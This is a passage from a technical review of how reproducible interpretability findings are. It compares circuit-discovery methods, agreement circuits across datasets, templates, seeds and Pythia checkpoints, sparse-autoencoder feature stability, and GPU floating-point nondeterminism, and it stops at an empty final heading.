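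Newly generated datasets gave more stable circuits than bootstrap ones, with a mean overlap of 0.790 over all tasks, compared with 0.561. For agreement, the Llama figures on the new datasets were 0.80 and 0.77. The difference between the two kinds of dataset is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. The indirect-object circuits of Llama-3.2-1B also had an error of 0.15 on the new datasets and 0.66 on the bootstrap ones. The datasets probably differed in some other way, such as the number of examples, so the gap in overlap can't be attributed to resampling alone.

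### Stable circuits that are still wrong

Méloux and colleagues also held the data fixed and varied the method. The table shows their agreement results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Overlap is measured against the median circuit, which is one of the seven and therefore scores 1.00.

| Scoring method | How examples are combined | Value used for patching | Edges | Overlap with median circuit | Circuit error |
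|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 18 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Slopes at the two prompts only | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 24 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Median | Corrupted prompt | 21 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Sum | Average | 24 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Sum | Average at each position | 22 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
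| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The scoring method mattered most. All four searches that blended inputs found similar circuits, while the other three overlapped with the median circuit by less than 0.6. The division was sharper in the original Llama-3.2-1B, with overlaps of at least 0.92 in one group and at most 0.42 in the other. On the other two tasks, some settings produced almost unrelated circuits, with overlaps as low as 0.07 and 0.09.

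None of the seven agreement circuits was faithful. Their outputs differed from the full model's on 73% to 76% of examples, even when the circuits shared nearly all their edges. A stable search can therefore repeatedly return the same inadequate circuit. The error measure may be too strict, since a circuit could keep the model's preference for "is" over "are" and still predict a different word overall. Still, an error this high gives no reason to think these edges reproduce the model's behaviour.

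Some of what Méloux and colleagues observed may come from using gradient methods to find circuits that were too small, although the evidence for this comes from a study with different models and prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC on harder agreement prompts, and their circuits for Pythia-1B had 151 edges on average. Across their five models, circuits kept an average of 89.5% to 93.8% of the full model's accuracy. On a copying task, they compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a gradient method, at equal circuit size. ACDC recovered 79% to 99% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while EAP-IG recovered only 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reproduce at least half of the full model's accuracy. Gradient methods score each edge separately, so the top edges may not connect into a working path.

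The choice of corruption also matters. Instead of changing "key" to "keys", a researcher can add random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's words. When Méloux and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, the circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2. These figures are averages over the tasks, but the problem clearly applies to agreement. Replacing "key" with "keys" isolates grammatical number, whereas noise also damages the word's meaning, so the two searches have different targets.

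### A more stable way to score edges

Better scoring can remove some of the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identify a flaw in EAP-IG. It gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, even if the value on the edge hardly changes during some steps and changes a lot during others. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each step's slope by the change in the edge's value during that step:

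CEAP score = sum over steps of (slope at the step × change in the edge's value during the step)

An example from their proof shows the difference. One edge's value rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3, and the output responds with slopes of 1, 0 and 1. The true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 2/3, which is what CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 10/9. A second edge has a true effect of 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the edges in the wrong order. (Wu and colleagues print scores three times as large for EAP-IG because of an arithmetic slip, but the order is the same.)

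Their theorem guarantees the right order only when the edges' contributions simply add up, which is not generally true of a whole transformer. To test CEAP on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 for each task and compared the circuits found on each set. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, including on agreement in GPT-2 XL. But they were not consistently more faithful. Four samples give only six pairs of circuits, which is little evidence for small differences.

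### Different sentence patterns, different circuits

Choosing different nouns for a template changes a circuit much less than changing the template does. Wu and colleagues used 15 agreement patterns, each in a singular and a plural version. They include "The [noun] from the [nouns]", "The [noun] next to the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] that the [noun]". In the last one, the next verb agrees with the second noun, as in "The teachers that the parent likes".

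They ran CEAP on each of 1,000 examples in GPT-2 small, with circuits large enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on average. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. A search that averages over all templates would combine these groups into one "agreement circuit" that may not describe how the model handles any particular sentence. The circuits in Pythia-160M also depended on the template.

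One possible reason is the position of the word that changes. In "The teachers that the parent", that word is "parent", the last word, so the model already has its grammatical number where it predicts the verb. In "The key to the cabinets", an attention head has to move the number from "key" to the end of the prompt, which would require different edges. Wu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

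They do examine what happens when two examples exchange circuits. The clean prompts were "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", as in "The teachers the parent likes". The circuits for these prompts had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126, or about 164 shared edges. The table gives the probability of verbs that agree with the clean prompt minus that of verbs with the opposite number.

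| Edges carrying the clean prompt's values | "The senators like …" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| All edges | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The example's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other example's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The negative score, −0.224, may show only that the borrowed circuit failed to transfer. This is a simpler explanation than Wu and colleagues' interpretation, that the circuit pushed the model toward the wrong verb. All the other edges carried values from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which should itself favour the wrong verb. If the borrowed circuit contributed nothing, the score would be that of the corrupted prompt, which Wu and colleagues don't give but which is probably negative.

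The other exchange worked much better. If the corrupted prompt did favour the other verb form, the borrowed circuit recovered at least 73% of the change that the full model makes on the "senators" example, although it contained only about 164 of the 712 edges in that example's own circuit. This result, from a single pair of examples, doesn't fully fit the explanation based on word position and suggests that circuits can perform similarly even when they share few edges.

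Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because a task can have an unlimited number of templates. They suggest defining a task as the set of examples that use the same circuit. That would make circuits more consistent within a task, but also make "each task has its own circuit" true by definition. Researchers who study agreement want to know whether the model treats sentences with agreement alike, so they have to define agreement by the grammar.

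They also tested whether models with fewer connections would use one circuit for all templates, using models trained to keep most of their weights at zero and programming tasks instead of agreement. Different templates still had different circuits. Overlap between templates increased as more weights became zero, but for one of the tasks, overlap with unrelated tasks increased by a similar amount, so the overlap may have increased only because the model had fewer edges to choose from.

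### Changing the nouns but not the pattern

Bayat Makou and colleagues got a different result when they varied only how common the nouns were. Every agreement prompt had six tokens, including a subject and a distractor of opposite number, and the model had to choose between "is" and "are". They sorted nouns into low, medium, high and very high bands by frequency in the Pythia models' training text, and added a control condition that sampled nouns in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three separate draws of examples for each of the five conditions in each of five models, which produced 75 agreement circuits.

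Their main comparison uses the low, medium and high bands, where they could match the nouns for length.

| Model | Average edges | Overlap: same band, new draw | Overlap: different bands | Advantage on own band, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 99 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 133 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 151 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.8 |
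| Pythia-1.4B | 386 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 1.1 |

Circuits from different bands clearly differed, but so did circuits from two draws of the same band. In Pythia-410M, circuits from the same band overlapped less than circuits from different bands. Someone who ran one search on rare nouns and another on common nouns could easily have mistaken this variation between draws for evidence of two mechanisms.

The last column shows how much more accurate a circuit was on its own band than on the other two. This advantage was statistically significant only for Pythia-410M, and it disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues set the excluded edges to zero instead of using values from the corrupted prompt. Its disappearance is weak evidence against a real effect, because setting edges to zero also reduced the circuits' accuracy to between 33% and 51%, so there was little accuracy left to compare. The researchers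 acknowledge that the two results for Pythia-410M don't differ significantly from each other.

They also tested the edges that were unique to one band. Suppose the edges common to all bands give 40% accuracy, and adding the edges found only for rare nouns raises this to 90% on rare nouns and 88% on common ones. The transfer efficiency is then 48/50, or 0.96. The actual values ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, so edges that looked specific to one band were almost as useful for nouns in other bands.

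Combining several searches gave a more dependable circuit. For each draw, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions' circuits. These combined circuits had 28 to 367 edges and on average matched the original circuits' accuracy to within 4%. Keeping only the edges found in all five conditions worked much worse. This would happen if some of the model's edges were interchangeable, since each circuit would need some of them but not always the same ones.

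These results are compatible with Wu's. Changing a rare noun to a common one leaves the grammar and the position of every word the same, while Wu and colleagues changed the sentence structure. Circuits that work equally well for rare and common nouns might still fail on a different template.

ACDC is also limited because it keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt at once. The same edge could carry the number of "key" in one case and the number of "cabinets" in another, and the circuit would not show the difference. Transfer may therefore look better than it would if the search treated each word position separately.

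### Which connections count when testing a circuit

A circuit's accuracy also depends on what the researcher leaves intact during the test. Suppose an attention head has edges to 50 later components, and the search selects two of them. An edge-level test keeps values from the clean prompt on only those two edges, while a source-level test keeps them on all 50 because the head is the source of at least one selected edge. The source-level test therefore evaluates a larger circuit than the one the search found.

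Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of words, then part of it again, and must predict the next word. They tested only the edges shared by the circuits from all five conditions. Accuracy was 12% to 62% at edge level and 51% to 99% at source level, and the gap reached 85 percentage points for Pythia-1.4B. The size of this gap shouldn't be applied to circuits in general, because the tested set was deliberately incomplete. In the four larger models, the complete copying circuits recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy at edge level, which leaves much less room for inflation. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not measure the gap for agreement.

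The choice of test can hide differences between circuits. Two circuits that use different edges from the same heads are identical in a source-level test, so they will get the same score even if the edges are not interchangeable.

Averaging faithfulness over examples creates another difficulty. Wu and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = change in the agreement measure produced by the circuit / change produced by the full model

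where both changes are from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Suppose the full model produces changes of 6 and 0.1 on two examples, and the circuit produces 5.4 and 0.5. The circuit is closer to the model on the second example, with an error of 0.4 instead of 0.6, but its faithfulness there is 5 instead of the ideal 1. On average, the ratios are 2.05 away from 1. If the researcher adds up the changes first, faithfulness is 5.9/6.1, or 0.97, which looks excellent.

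Extreme values like this do occur. On one agreement example in GPT-2 small, the faithfulness of a 31-edge circuit differed from 1 by 0.27, but the difference rose to about 80 as Wu and colleagues added more edges. They found that such values mostly come from examples on which the full model itself barely distinguishes the two verb forms, and they recommend adding up the changes first. This prevents a few examples from dominating the result, but it also lets errors in opposite directions cancel, as they partly do here.

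### Noise, spare routes or separate mechanisms

A circuit that changes with the examples used to find it could be an unreliable finding. Méloux and colleagues argue that results from a single dataset are not dependable and should come with a measure of their stability. Their agreement circuits for the Llama models support this view, because the circuits were both unstable and unfaithful. Since none of them reproduced the model's computation, they can't be equally good versions of it.

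Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different sets of edges can implement the same computation. Suppose two attention heads both carry the subject's number to the verb's position, and either one is enough. ACDC can remove the first head it tests, because the other still carries the number, but then it has to keep the second. A slight change in the examples could make it keep the first instead, so the two searches would return different circuits, both of them faithful.

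Their agreement circuits fit this explanation well because they are accurate and transfer between bands. The copying results are similar. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three draws from the same band, but across the five models, circuits were on average about as accurate on examples from another draw as on examples from their own.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked whether their tests could detect a real difference, since high transfer would mean little if they could not. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One symbol signalled that the model should copy from the prompt, and another that it should answer from a memorised table. In six models, they first confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule, and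 edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect mechanisms this distinct, but mechanisms in a large pretrained model may share many components, which would make them harder to separate.

By this standard, the template results don't settle whether the model uses separate mechanisms for different templates. Separate mechanisms would produce the near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues found, which is far lower than the overlap between noun-frequency bands. But overlap compares only the edges that a search selected. In the one exchange of circuits that they describe in detail, one circuit transferred fairly well and the other did not. Exchanging circuits between all the templates, with an edge-level test and the corrupted prompts' own scores for comparison, would give much better evidence.

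Even successful transfer would not show whether the model has spare routes or the search included unnecessary edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that researchers would have to disable several circuits to find out. One way is to take two circuits found using different sets of sentences and disable the edges unique to each, leaving the rest of the model intact.

| Explanation | Disable A's unique edges | Disable B's unique edges | Disable both |
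|---|---|---|---|
| The unique edges are noise | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| A and B contain interchangeable routes | Little effect | Little effect | Large loss |
| A and B are separate mechanisms | Large loss on A's sentences | Large loss on B's sentences | Large loss on both |

If the model had a third route, disabling both sets would also have little effect, and the sets would look like noise. The test therefore needs circuits from many searches and, for comparison, random sets of edges of the same size.

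If circuits found on 10,000 examples overlap much more than circuits found on 100, sampling noise caused much of the variation among the latter. But even perfect overlap would not prove that the circuit is unique, because with enough data, a search that always follows the same rule will tend to make the same choice between two interchangeable heads. A second search method, or the same method with the edges in a different order, could choose the other head.

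## Internal mechanisms across training runs and checkpoints

Training a model further or retraining it from another seed changes the weights that a circuit search examines. Researchers who compare the search results must therefore decide what counts as the same mechanism.

### What could recur

There is no reason to expect a head with a given number to have the same function in two training runs. The heads in a layer run in parallel and the model adds up their outputs, so swapping heads 3 and 7 with their weights doesn't change the model's predictions. Neurons within a layer are interchangeable in the same way. The numbering is consistent across checkpoints of a single run, because head 7 at one checkpoint is an updated version of head 7 at the previous one. The order of the layers also matters in every run, since each layer works on the output of earlier ones.

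It is more reasonable to expect a second run to contain a head with the same role, such as moving the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Two models could also follow the same algorithm but divide each of its steps among different numbers of heads. If a fixed transformation, such as a rotation, turns one model's activations into the other's, the two models represent sentences in geometrically equivalent ways, but they might still compute the verb differently.

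### Agreement in eleven training runs

Yao and colleagues tested this for agreement by comparing components throughout training in their ten runs of Pythia-410M and one of Pythia-1B. Their prompts put a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". They found the components using 400 minimal pairs that were separate from their test set.

They judged components by sufficiency, which compares the effect of patching with that of changing the subject's number, and by necessity, where G is again the agreement gap:

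necessity = (G − G with the component averaged) / G

In the final Pythia-1B, for example, the gap is +3.48 for the original prompts and −3.48 for their partners, a difference of 6.96. Averaging one circuit's activations reduces the original gap by 2.72, to +0.76, so the circuit's necessity is 2.72/3.48, or 78%. Patching the same circuit shifts the original gap by 5.77, to −2.29, so the circuit's sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83%.

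The models learned agreement early. At step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% and a median gap of 3.35, compared with 91.7% and 3.39 at the end. The components behind this fairly steady behaviour changed much more. The table shows how many neurons at the subject's position Yao and colleagues needed to reach 50% on both measures, and which attention head had the largest effect. A head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency, and L22 H11 means head 11 in layer 22, counting from zero.

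| Run | Neurons, step 2,000 | Neurons, step 143,000 | Leading head, step 2,000 | Leading head, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, seed 0 | 766 | 12 | L22 H11 (70%) | L22 H11 (65%) |
| Seed 1 | 462 | 6 | L19 H15 (90%) | L19 H15 (81%) |
| Seed 2 | 345 | 48 | L23 H10 (49%) | L21 H9 (34%) |
| Seed 3 | 491 | 30 | L23 H11 (56%) | L23 H0 (53%) |
| Seed 4 | 446 | 255 | L17 H8 (94%) | L22 H6 (71%) |
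| Seed 5 | 477 | 29 | L20 H15 (80%) | L20 H15 (88%) |
| Seed 6 | 569 | 8 | L21 H6 (42%) | L22 H4 (56%) |
| Seed 7 | 473 | 14 | L17 H3 (69%) | L17 H3 (51%) |
| Seed 8 | 467 | 14 | L22 H7 (85%) | L16 H13 (49%) |
| Seed 9 | 472 | 58 | L23 H1 (59%) | L16 H14 (32%) |
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 31 | L15 H7 (49%) | L13 H7 (67%) |

Every run's circuit had fewer neurons at the end than at step 2,000, though the decline was not steady. After its lowest point, the count more than doubled in seed 2 (from 23 to 48) and seed 9 (from 24 to 58). Small changes mean little, because the researchers tested only circuit sizes that were powers of two and estimated the values in between.

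The decline could come from the method used to rank neurons, if it works badly early in training. Yao and colleagues checked this in Pythia-1B by measuring how much of the benefit of 1,024 neurons came from the top 16. For necessity, the share rose from 12% at step 2,000 to 52% at the end of training, and a second version of the ranking gave 11% and 55%. The trend therefore doesn't depend on the version, but the membership of large circuits might, because the two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

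The PolyPythias' developers had already identified seeds 3 and 4 as outliers because their training loss suddenly jumped. The number of neurons in their circuits jumped at the same points, around step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4. Seed 3 kept its ability to handle agreement, yet none of the 12 neurons in its circuit at step 50,000 were among the 30 in its final circuit. A behavioural test would not have detected this change. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to handle agreement and had to relearn it. Yao and colleagues think that training ended before its new circuit could shrink.

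No run had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000. Requiring all three to match is a demanding test, because the third head's score can be so low that its rank means little. In Pythia-1B, the third head scored 7% at the earlier checkpoint and 6% at the later one. The top head is more informative, and it changed in Pythia-1B and in six of the ten smaller models.

The role was much more stable than the head that filled it. At the end of training, the leader was a differently numbered head in each of the ten smaller models, but it was always in the last third of the layers. If every layer were equally likely to contain the leader, this would happen about once in 59,000 times, though that figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the boundary was chosen after looking at the results. The leader's contribution varied widely, with final scores from 32% to 88%. A researcher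 who had trained only seed 5 might have reported that a single head carries nearly all the information about grammatical number, which would describe seed 9 poorly.

### A new route in Pythia-1B

In Pythia-1B, head L15 H7 fell from 49% at step 2,000 to 4% at the end of training, while L13 H7 rose from outside the top five to 67%. To test which head a neuron acted through, Yao and colleagues patched the neuron twice, once normally and once with a head's input from that neuron's position held fixed. Any effect that disappears the second time must have passed through that head. Early in training, most of the top-ranked neurons that acted through these two heads did so through L15 H7, and by the end most did so through L13 H7.

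The new head also comes to draw more of its information from the preposition. At step 5,000, its connection from the preposition had about a twentieth of the effect of its connection from the subject, and by the end of training it had about half. Some information about grammatical number must therefore reach the preposition before this head reads it, so the computation seems to have gained a step as well as switched to a different head.

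For the final checkpoint, Yao and colleagues built a much smaller circuit of 18 neurons and head L13 H7, with 78% necessity and 83% sufficiency. Intervening on the same head and all of the roughly 115,000 neurons in the part of the model they searched gives only slightly higher figures of 83% and 88%. Ten of the 18 neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns, and the other eight act where the model predicts the verb.

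The researchers acknowledge that they used manual judgement to build the circuit. They took high-ranking neurons, added by hand a few that another method had suggested, and removed three of the 21 candidates because these had little effect. They don't guarantee that the resulting circuit is the smallest or best. Another team can test the remaining 18 neurons on the published weights, but it can't repeat the selection as a fixed procedure and might reasonably choose different neurons.

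The finished circuit did well on new material, with a sufficiency of 82% for nouns that the researchers had not used to find it, 85% for new verbs and 82% for sentences from Wikipedia. Sufficiency dropped to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The neurons that act at the prediction position may therefore work mainly after a noun. All these tests used one checkpoint of one run, so they show how widely the circuit applies within that model but not whether a retrained Pythia-1B would have a similar one.

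### The same algorithm with different heads

Earlier work on Pythia found that attention heads can change while the algorithm stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits throughout training in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names for the indirect-object task at about step 2,000 and stopped at about step 14,000. Other heads took over, and the model continued to perform well.

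They worked out the algorithm from the final checkpoint. For "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to steer the model away from "John", and a last group raises the probability of "Mary" or lowers that of "John". Tigges and colleagues then measured the importance of each step at earlier checkpoints:

importance of a step = effect of disabling its heads / effect of disabling everything that could feed the next step

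The scores were generally above 50% and did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed. This is good evidence that the same steps remained important. It is weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because the researchers looked only for steps they had found at the end of training, and other steps could also have contributed at a score of 50%.

Agreement was one of their four tasks, but they examined only performance, circuit size and component overlap for it. Their conclusion about a stable algorithm therefore rests on the indirect-object task, and the new route through the preposition in Pythia-1B is a reason not to extend that conclusion to agreement without a test. They did not compare training seeds, but each model size is a separate training run, so finding similar steps in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights suggests that the algorithm can recur. However, the smallest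 of these models did not use one type of head that the others did.

The attention head that matters most can also change during training in tasks outside syntax. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia-14M distinguishes meanings of a word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Disabling one head did the most damage early in training, and disabling its neighbour did the most damage later. They warn against assuming that training with another seed will produce the same specialised heads.

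### Equivalent representations

If heads and neurons don't match across runs, the activations as a whole still might. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, examined this with 25 BERT models that differ only in their pretraining seed. They averaged each model's activations over the words of a sentence, which gives one list of 768 numbers per sentence at each layer. Then they looked for a reversible function g that turns one model's lists, X, into another's, Y, with the smallest possible error:

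error = distance between g(X) and Y

Ren and colleagues call two models perfectly similar if a smooth, reversible function makes this error zero. Taken literally, this standard is too easy to meet on any finite set of sentences, because a sufficiently flexible function can match even two models that have little in common, as long as different sentences get different activations. A match becomes informative when the function is fairly simple and also works on sentences not used to fit it. Ren and colleagues tested their function on separate sentences. It is a neural network designed to be reversible, and it can capture relationships that a linear method misses.

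In a trial with a known right answer, the network's error was 0.006, compared with 0.14 for the best linear method. The trial favoured the network, because a random network of the same kind had produced the second set of activations. By this method, earlier layers of the BERT models matched better than later ones and attention weights matched better than activations, but the match no longer held after fine-tuning.

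This suggests that a finding about an early layer is more likely to hold in another seed than one about a late layer, where Pythia's leading agreement heads were. But the study doesn't test this directly. It averages activations over whole sentences, so it can't show which word's activation holds the subject's number, and its sentences came from tests of inference, sentiment and paraphrase. Two models could match well on these averages and still handle "The key to the cabinets" differently.

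### Features from sparse autoencoders

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers study features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. These directions are the features, and researchers hope each one corresponds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. The studies described here varied only the autoencoder's seed and kept the language model fixed.

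Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activation. They matched features between the two autoencoders and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both directions (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular). The autoencoders for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of them, and those for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 each, shared 30%. Even when nine autoencoders were trained for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

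A feature can have a sensible description even if a second autoencoder does not find it. In one autoencoder, a feature responded to words such as "the" in formal and legal language, and this description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91 out of 1. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded mostly to punctuation and short connecting words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often individual features recur across runs. A feature reappeared in 75% of the other autoencoders on average, but few features were near that average. Most recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, but the two studies used different models, matching rules and numbers of features, and Paulo and Belrose found less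 overlap between autoencoders with more features.

Many unstable features seem to describe the same part of the activation space in different ways. Suppose one autoencoder learns three perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3. This is just under the threshold of 0.7, so every feature counts as missing from the other autoencoder. On a larger scale, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of the activation space, although few matched individually.

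The results are fairly encouraging for syntax. Automatic descriptions mentioned phrases, syntactic roles and constructions more often for stable features, and word fragments, capital letters and punctuation more often for unstable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of descriptions of stable features and 4.1% of descriptions of unstable ones. Removing stable features also damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

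The autoencoder's seed still adds variation to syntactic circuits. Yao and colleagues mention earlier work that built agreement circuits from autoencoder features, and those circuits could change with a new autoencoder even if the language model stayed the same. Comparisons of features across two language models therefore need a baseline, which is the overlap between autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds. A 40% overlap between models, though it looks low, would be about as high as the overlap Paulo and Belrose found for a single model.

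### Grammatical units and the meaning of "consistent"

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) reports that grammatical units are consistent across sentences, which is different from consistency across training runs. A unit is one number in a layer's output activations. For each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms, the researchers selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They did this separately on two halves of the sentence pairs and compared the selections.

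Averaged over seven language models, the two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the paradigm (Jaccard index 0.46 to 0.91), compared with 1% expected by chance. Both halves came from the same template and the same checkpoint, so the figures show that the selection is stable across samples of similar sentences, but they do not measure the effect of retraining.

Units that were selected consistently did not necessarily have much effect on accuracy. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the drop was 20.9 points in Gemma and 0.8 in DeepSeek. Across paradigms, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently the units were selected and how much accuracy fell without them.

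Their main finding is more relevant to other training runs. On average across seven separately trained models of different designs, subject-verb agreement paradigms shared 23% of their units with other kinds of agreement, such as "these books", but only 7% with constructions that don't involve agreement. The comparison is made within each model, so unit 500 in one model doesn't have to correspond to unit 500 in another. Other researchers can therefore test the finding on any model, including a retrained copy.

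### What one checkpoint can establish

A study of one checkpoint can show that a mechanism exists there, and therefore that this kind of training can produce it. The evidence for L13 H7 in the final Pythia-1B is strong in this sense, and further training runs could not overturn it. But the same study can't show how common the mechanism is. If a mechanism appears in all of n independent runs, the lowest true frequency compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

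lowest frequency = 0.05^(1/n)

If every run examined develops the mechanism, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of all runs that develop it is 5% for one independent run and 74% for ten. Showing at the same confidence level that at least 95% of runs develop the mechanism would take 59 runs without an exception.

A claim about a particular head or neuron also needs to specify the training checkpoint. A correct analysis of Pythia-1B at step 2,000 would have identified L15 H7 as the main carrier of number, but that checkpoint alone could not have shown that another head would replace it. Testing later checkpoints would have revealed the change without any new training. Such tests take little compute for models of this size. Yao and colleagues ranked all the neurons at one word position in about 40 seconds on one graphics processor. Checking other seeds takes just as little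 compute when the runs are already published, but their study includes only one run of Pythia-1B, so it does not show whether the agreement circuit would develop the same way in another run.

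## Hardware and floating-point arithmetic

The same weights, sentences and scoring rule can produce slightly different probabilities on different machines. Computers round after almost every operation, and the rounding error depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can vary between machines.

### Why the order of addition matters

Language models usually run in one of three number formats. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, while FP16 and BF16 use 16. BF16 covers a much wider range of values than FP16 but keeps fewer significant digits.

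| Format | Bits for the digits | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 256 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00003 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.25 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 7 | 2 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |

BF16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between them, and the standard rule then picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, which is 256. The total therefore depends on which numbers the computer adds first:

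(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

GPUs usually keep a running total in a more precise format than BF16, so they lose much less than this at each addition. But they still round the final total to BF16 before the next step.

Each number in a layer's output is typically a sum of hundreds or thousands of products. A GPU splits this sum into parts, computes them in parallel and adds the results. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the split depends on the size of the input, including the batch size, which is the number of texts the GPU processes together. The lengths of the other texts in the batch can also affect the split, because the software usually pads shorter texts to match the longest one.

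The type of GPU can also affect results. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that different GPU models use different multiplication routines, and that their matrix units round in ways the manufacturer doesn't document. These differences don't depend on random numbers, so fixing the seed doesn't remove them. A software library's "deterministic" setting makes a run repeat exactly at a fixed batch size, but changing the batch size can still change the result.

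### Generated text

These differences have their largest effects when a model generates text. If two words are nearly tied for the highest probability, rounding can determine which one the model generates, and every later word then depends on different preceding text.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable next token, so in principle each model should have given the same answers under every set-up. The least stable was a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working. On 30 competition maths problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across set-ups was 9.2 percentage points in BF16 (equivalent to fewer than three problems), 5.7 in FP16 and zero in FP32. On a larger set of maths problems,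 the standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.0 percentage points, but more than 90% of the model's answers still differed in wording across set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one set-up, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% under another. The difference between their log probabilities fell from 0.125 to almost zero. This is probably a single rounding step in a logit, the raw score that a model's last layer gives each token, since BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

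Cooper and colleagues estimate how such changes build up. If p is the chance that rounding changes any one token, then for a text of L tokens

chance that the text changes = 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has a 0.3% chance of changing, a 300-token answer changes 59% of the time. In tests on three types of GPU, 31% to 100% of BF16 answers differed between at least two of the GPUs, depending on the model and benchmark. A syntax test that asks for a one-word judgement should therefore be much more repeatable than one that lets the model reason first.

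Changes in the prompt can look like hardware effects. The standard prompt format for Llama-3.2 includes the current date, so runs on different days give the model different prompts. Before Cooper and colleagues held the date constant, the changing date caused output differences on up to 37.6% of prompts that otherwise gave identical output.

### Token probabilities across accelerators

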